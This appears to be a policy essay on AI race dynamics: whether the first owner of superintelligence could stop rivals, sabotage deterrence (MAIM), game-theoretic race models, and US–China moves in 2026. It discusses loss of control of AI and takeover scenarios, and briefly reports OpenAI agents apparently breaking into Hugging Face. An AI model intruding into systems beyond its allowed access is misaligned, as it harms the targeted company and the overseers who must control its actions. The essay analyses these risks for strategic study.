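In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply of chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually see that they were better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

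This is much gentler than conquest, and several governments would hold power rather than one. But if it worked, the coalition's rivals would stop trying to match it, which comes close to meeting Sandberg's second condition. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed adversary could turn down the offer without much fear of invasion.

In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that a temporary American lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he doubted that nuclear deterrence would necessarily hold against very powerful AI, which he suggested might find ways to locate submarines or interfere with launch warnings. He still wanted democracies to use AI for defence, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. He also named AI companies, by implication including his own, among those that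 might misuse such power.

Companies have made promises about this too. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

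Delaney thinks an AI's refusal to help its own country disempower others would be a strong safeguard (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*). A refusal could matter a great deal if the owner needed AI for every stage of an attack. But the owner could retrain the model, and a government that took over a company would not have to keep the company's promises.

All of these promises come from people who do not yet have the power they are promising not to abuse. The American government's restraint between 1945 and 1949 is somewhat better evidence, because the government had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But it expected to lose much of Europe if it attacked the Soviet Union. A first owner that believed it could win safely would face a temptation that Truman did not.

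## Could the owner stop rival projects, or would rivals act first?

To keep its monopoly, a first owner would have to find every serious rival project and stop it in time. Detecting rivals was one of Sandberg's conditions for dominance, and the United States did not meet it with the first Soviet bomb. AI projects are in some ways easier to spot than Soviet reactors were, and in other ways much harder.

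### What the owner could see

Large data centres are hard to hide. One that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. It needs power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite pictures, and hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories make.

But a satellite picture doesn't show what the computers are doing. A company can use the same building to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A better training method may fit on a few pages, and a copied model fits on a portable drive. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

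A developer may not know what its own AI systems are doing, and a foreign government would usually know less. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Small projects are likely to become a bigger problem over time. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four years and 140 in six. Those 140 chips would fit in a large room. Progress in algorithms may slow, but Rendall and colleagues expect it to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

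Governments have missed much larger projects than that. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments began to understand its size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The owner would also need to find nearly all of its rivals. If there were 20 hidden projects and it had a 95 percent chance of finding each one, it would find all 20 only about 36 percent of the time.

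### Who would do the policing?

A company can't search a competitor's offices, let alone a foreign military laboratory, so a company that owned the first superintelligence would need a government's help or an army of its own to stop its rivals. The American government could inspect data centres at home, put pressure on its allies and cut off the supply of chips. To inspect data centres in China or Russia, it would need permission or would have to use force against a country with nuclear weapons.

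A superintelligent AI could do much of the routine work of finding rival projects, such as reading intercepted messages and comparing electricity bills with declared uses. It would be less useful against a project that kept its computers off outside networks and its staff away from telephones.

Stopping a project once may not end it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s but discovered the scale of the secret programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

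How long the owner would have to police rivals depends on what a late rival could do. If the owner's lead was growing, a rival that reached today's level five years from now might be too weak to compete, but it might still be able to design a deadly pathogen. An owner that feared destruction as well as competition would have to keep watching indefinitely, while more and more people became able to build such a system.

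### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals can watch the leader too, and the leader is probably easier to find than they are, because it has some of the largest data centres and sells products that anyone can test. If rivals believe the leader is about to gain power over them, they have a reason to act first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

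A state trying to stop a rival's AI project could start by spying on it to find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly spoil the training so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, the state could openly disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues thought these would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

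The aim is to persuade the leader not to try, since a government gains little by starting a project it expects others to wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the powers to make the order of escalation clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They opposed a single national project like the Manhattan Project, partly because satellites would easily spot its large site and rivals would see it as a threat.

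The threat of sabotage is weak if the damage is short-lived. If the leader is six months ahead and a cyberattack sets it back three months, it is still ahead, and it will probably guard its computers better next time.

### Would the threat work?

Sabotage requires rivals to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, compares the plan with his 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Under that proposal, members would be willing to bomb a data centre run in breach of the agreement. It assumes that there is a level of progress governments can watch for, and that they can step in before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

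False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is close to superintelligence. Its warning system raises the alarm 90 percent of the time if the rival really is close, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is close is only about 32 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false.

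Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to reduce this uncertainty. That is plausible for now, because AI companies employ thousands of people and have weaker security than weapons laboratories. But a leader that feared sabotage would tighten its security, so its rivals would know less just as they became more worried.

Another difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because nobody has to guess whether a nuclear attack has happened. The natural red line for AI is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people. But AI is taking over this research gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell a laboratory that had automated 95 percent of the work from one that had automated all of it, even though the second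 might be progressing much faster.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. And if both countries had to watch each other for a danger that neither could clearly recognise, he expects them to become almost paranoid and quick to attack by mistake.

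Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War rivals didn't attack each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if its rival was clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

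Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They thought capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it would be sensible to agree on measures that make the threats more stable.

This is a decent reply to people who think nobody would attempt sabotage, but a less convincing one to Mazarr, who fears that governments would attempt it at the wrong moment. An official policy of sabotage might make governments more willing to act on a false alarm.

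### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They also assume that states care most about survival, and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous for the country that tried it.

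They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a very sudden jump in military power and could overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, other countries can keep up or interfere.

A country that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its existence, and would have to attack before the system was finished. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might start a war, but the attacker might prefer that risk to certain defeat.

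Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or its rivals might hold back because they expect to win the race themselves, in which case the leader can't count on winning.

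A leading country that avoided war would still have to keep control of the AI, which would be especially hard after the sudden progress that the case for racing assumes. If the government did keep control, whoever ran the project would have enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive it. If a country had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each of these three dangers (war, loss of control of the AI, and the collapse of its democracy), it would avoid all three only about half the time.

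Their argument is most effective against people who are certain that the winner would dominate. A government that expects only a useful advantage can reject it, but also has less reason to race.

The argument is less helpful to a country that believes its rival is already racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They think an agreement with inspections could solve it, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That distinction seems doubtful in 2026, because companies build the most advanced models for paying customers, and a system that writes commercial software can also write the code for its successor.

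### Total tech wars

Hanson warned in 2008 that expecting a winner-take-all contest could help bring one about. In "Total Tech Wars", a post in his debate with Yudkowsky, he observed that every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war between winners and losers. If people believe that the other side wants total victory and that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, they will refuse to share anything and will put all their resources into winning. Their opponents then have to do the same, so Hanson concluded that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does.

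Hanson accepted that one group might suddenly gain enormous wealth from a breakthrough, for example in copying human minds onto computers. But he thought that the prospect of such a gain doesn't have to cause a total war. Most competition takes place under laws that protect property, and the winners rarely use their gains to destroy the losers. He wanted people to watch for evidence that others were preparing for a total war, but to avoid careless talk that others could take as evidence of the same thing. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the value of coming first.

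Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He argued that whether one group can take everything depends on the technology, and that saying so is not a moral position. He added that a group able to take over wouldn't have to use that power to shoot or starve people. He thought a well-designed AI could become a singleton and leave people free to run their own lives. He found a future without a singleton abhorrent, as many powerful groups would waste most of the universe's resources on seizing and defending territory.

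Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky was right that discussing a dangerous technology politely doesn't make it safe. But Hanson's point is about how people behave before anyone knows what the technology can do, when they have to act on their beliefs. Yudkowsky's reply also gives rivals little reassurance, since they can't check whether somebody else's singleton will be kind.

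RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that gives Hanson some support. The participants discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. The kind of advantage they thought China would gain affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against China's progress. The case was imaginary, and real leaders might be more careful.

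### RAND's game of the race to AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the choice between racing and holding back into a simple game. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The game uses four quantities:

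- *A* is the benefit to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the smaller benefit to the other country, which adopts AGI later.
- *x* is the chance that a country comes first if it keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the expected cost of catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI or starting a war. Both countries bear it if either of them accelerates.

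If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. The table uses invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3.

| What the countries do | Payoff to country 1 | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 70 | 70 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 77 | 62 |
| Only country 2 accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 53 | 38 |
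| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 65 | 50 |

When accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 5, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 65, although they would have got 70 if both had held back.

When the cost is 20, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since it gets 70 instead of 62. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate, since it gets 50 instead of 38. It is stable for both countries to hold back and also for both to accelerate, so to reach the better outcome, each has to convince the other that it will hold back. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

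A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before counting the cost of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than this gain, and in a coordination game if *c* is more. Here the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12.

In this game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 12 divided by *c*. That threshold is 60 percent when *c* is 20, but only 10 percent when *c* is 120. Inspections could therefore make a large difference when the expected catastrophe is moderate, and matter less when it is enormous.

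Belief in a dominant technology changes the game by lowering *B*, the benefit the loser expects. Suppose the cost is 15 and *B* is 40. The cost is above the dividing line of 12, so cooperation is possible. If both governments come to believe that the loser will get nothing, the dividing line rises to 20 and they face a prisoner's dilemma. Only their expectations have changed, as in Hanson's warning.

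#### What happens if the race takes years

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one develops AGI. Until then, they earn something from ordinary AI progress. Each country can then promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats.

Suppose *c* is 5, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, both countries earn 3 if they both hold back and 1 if they both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, holding back is worth about 97 to each country in the long run, and cheating is worth about 78. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back is worth 73 and cheating is worth 73.5. The threat of punishment no longer deters cheating, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

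Agreements may therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still looks distant, which is also when governments have the least reason to negotiate them. Countries can also punish cheating only if they notice it. Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for restraint between adversaries, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its weapons programme after joining.

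The game leaves out sabotage and assumes that both countries agree about the benefits and risks. It also assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if a second racer added to the danger. In the numerical example, a country should hold back even against a racing rival if joining would add more than 12 to the expected loss.

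### When a pause would pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a country might pause out of self-interest. In its two-country game, one country can be ahead, nobody is sure how hard superintelligence is to build, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

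They found four possible situations. If a catastrophe looks bad enough, both countries pause. If losing looks worse, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both would prefer to pause, but each has to trust the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

In a simplified calculation, whether a country should pause depends heavily on the 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth nothing. If two equal countries both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone is certain to finish first, and the expected value of racing is 0.85 minus 15 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. It should pause if a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe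 win would be good. If the risk is 1 percent, the catastrophe would have to be more than 49 times as bad.

Nearly everyone would say human extinction passes the first test, and many would say it passes the second. But a government that thinks the risk is close to zero will race either way, so the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the technology is. Roussel and colleagues think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present, although they see signs that governments and the public are becoming more worried. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

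### Riding out the danger

Some analysts would rather prepare for a rival's success than try to prevent it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, and do not propose winning the race or slowing it down. The Cold War powers made themselves safer in a similar way, by building forces that could survive an attack.

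Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. It would also disperse and protect its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no country would face a single moment when it had to strike or surrender.

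If both countries did this successfully, neither could easily stop the other's project, and Sandberg's conditions would be harder to meet. But hidden and scattered data centres are also harder to inspect, which could hinder a verified agreement. And if Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, a country that had promised not to interfere might have waited too long.

### What governments are doing

American leaders talk as though they are in a race, but they don't always act like it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that the United States is "leading China, and all others". They also note that his administration has repeatedly loosened chip export controls and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to rule the world would be very unlikely to let its main rival buy those chips.

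China shows less sign of believing in a race to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story about a Chinese race for superintelligence. However, public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the story.

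The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could help stop a false alarm from leading to an attack, but neither country would learn from it what the other was training.

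The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".
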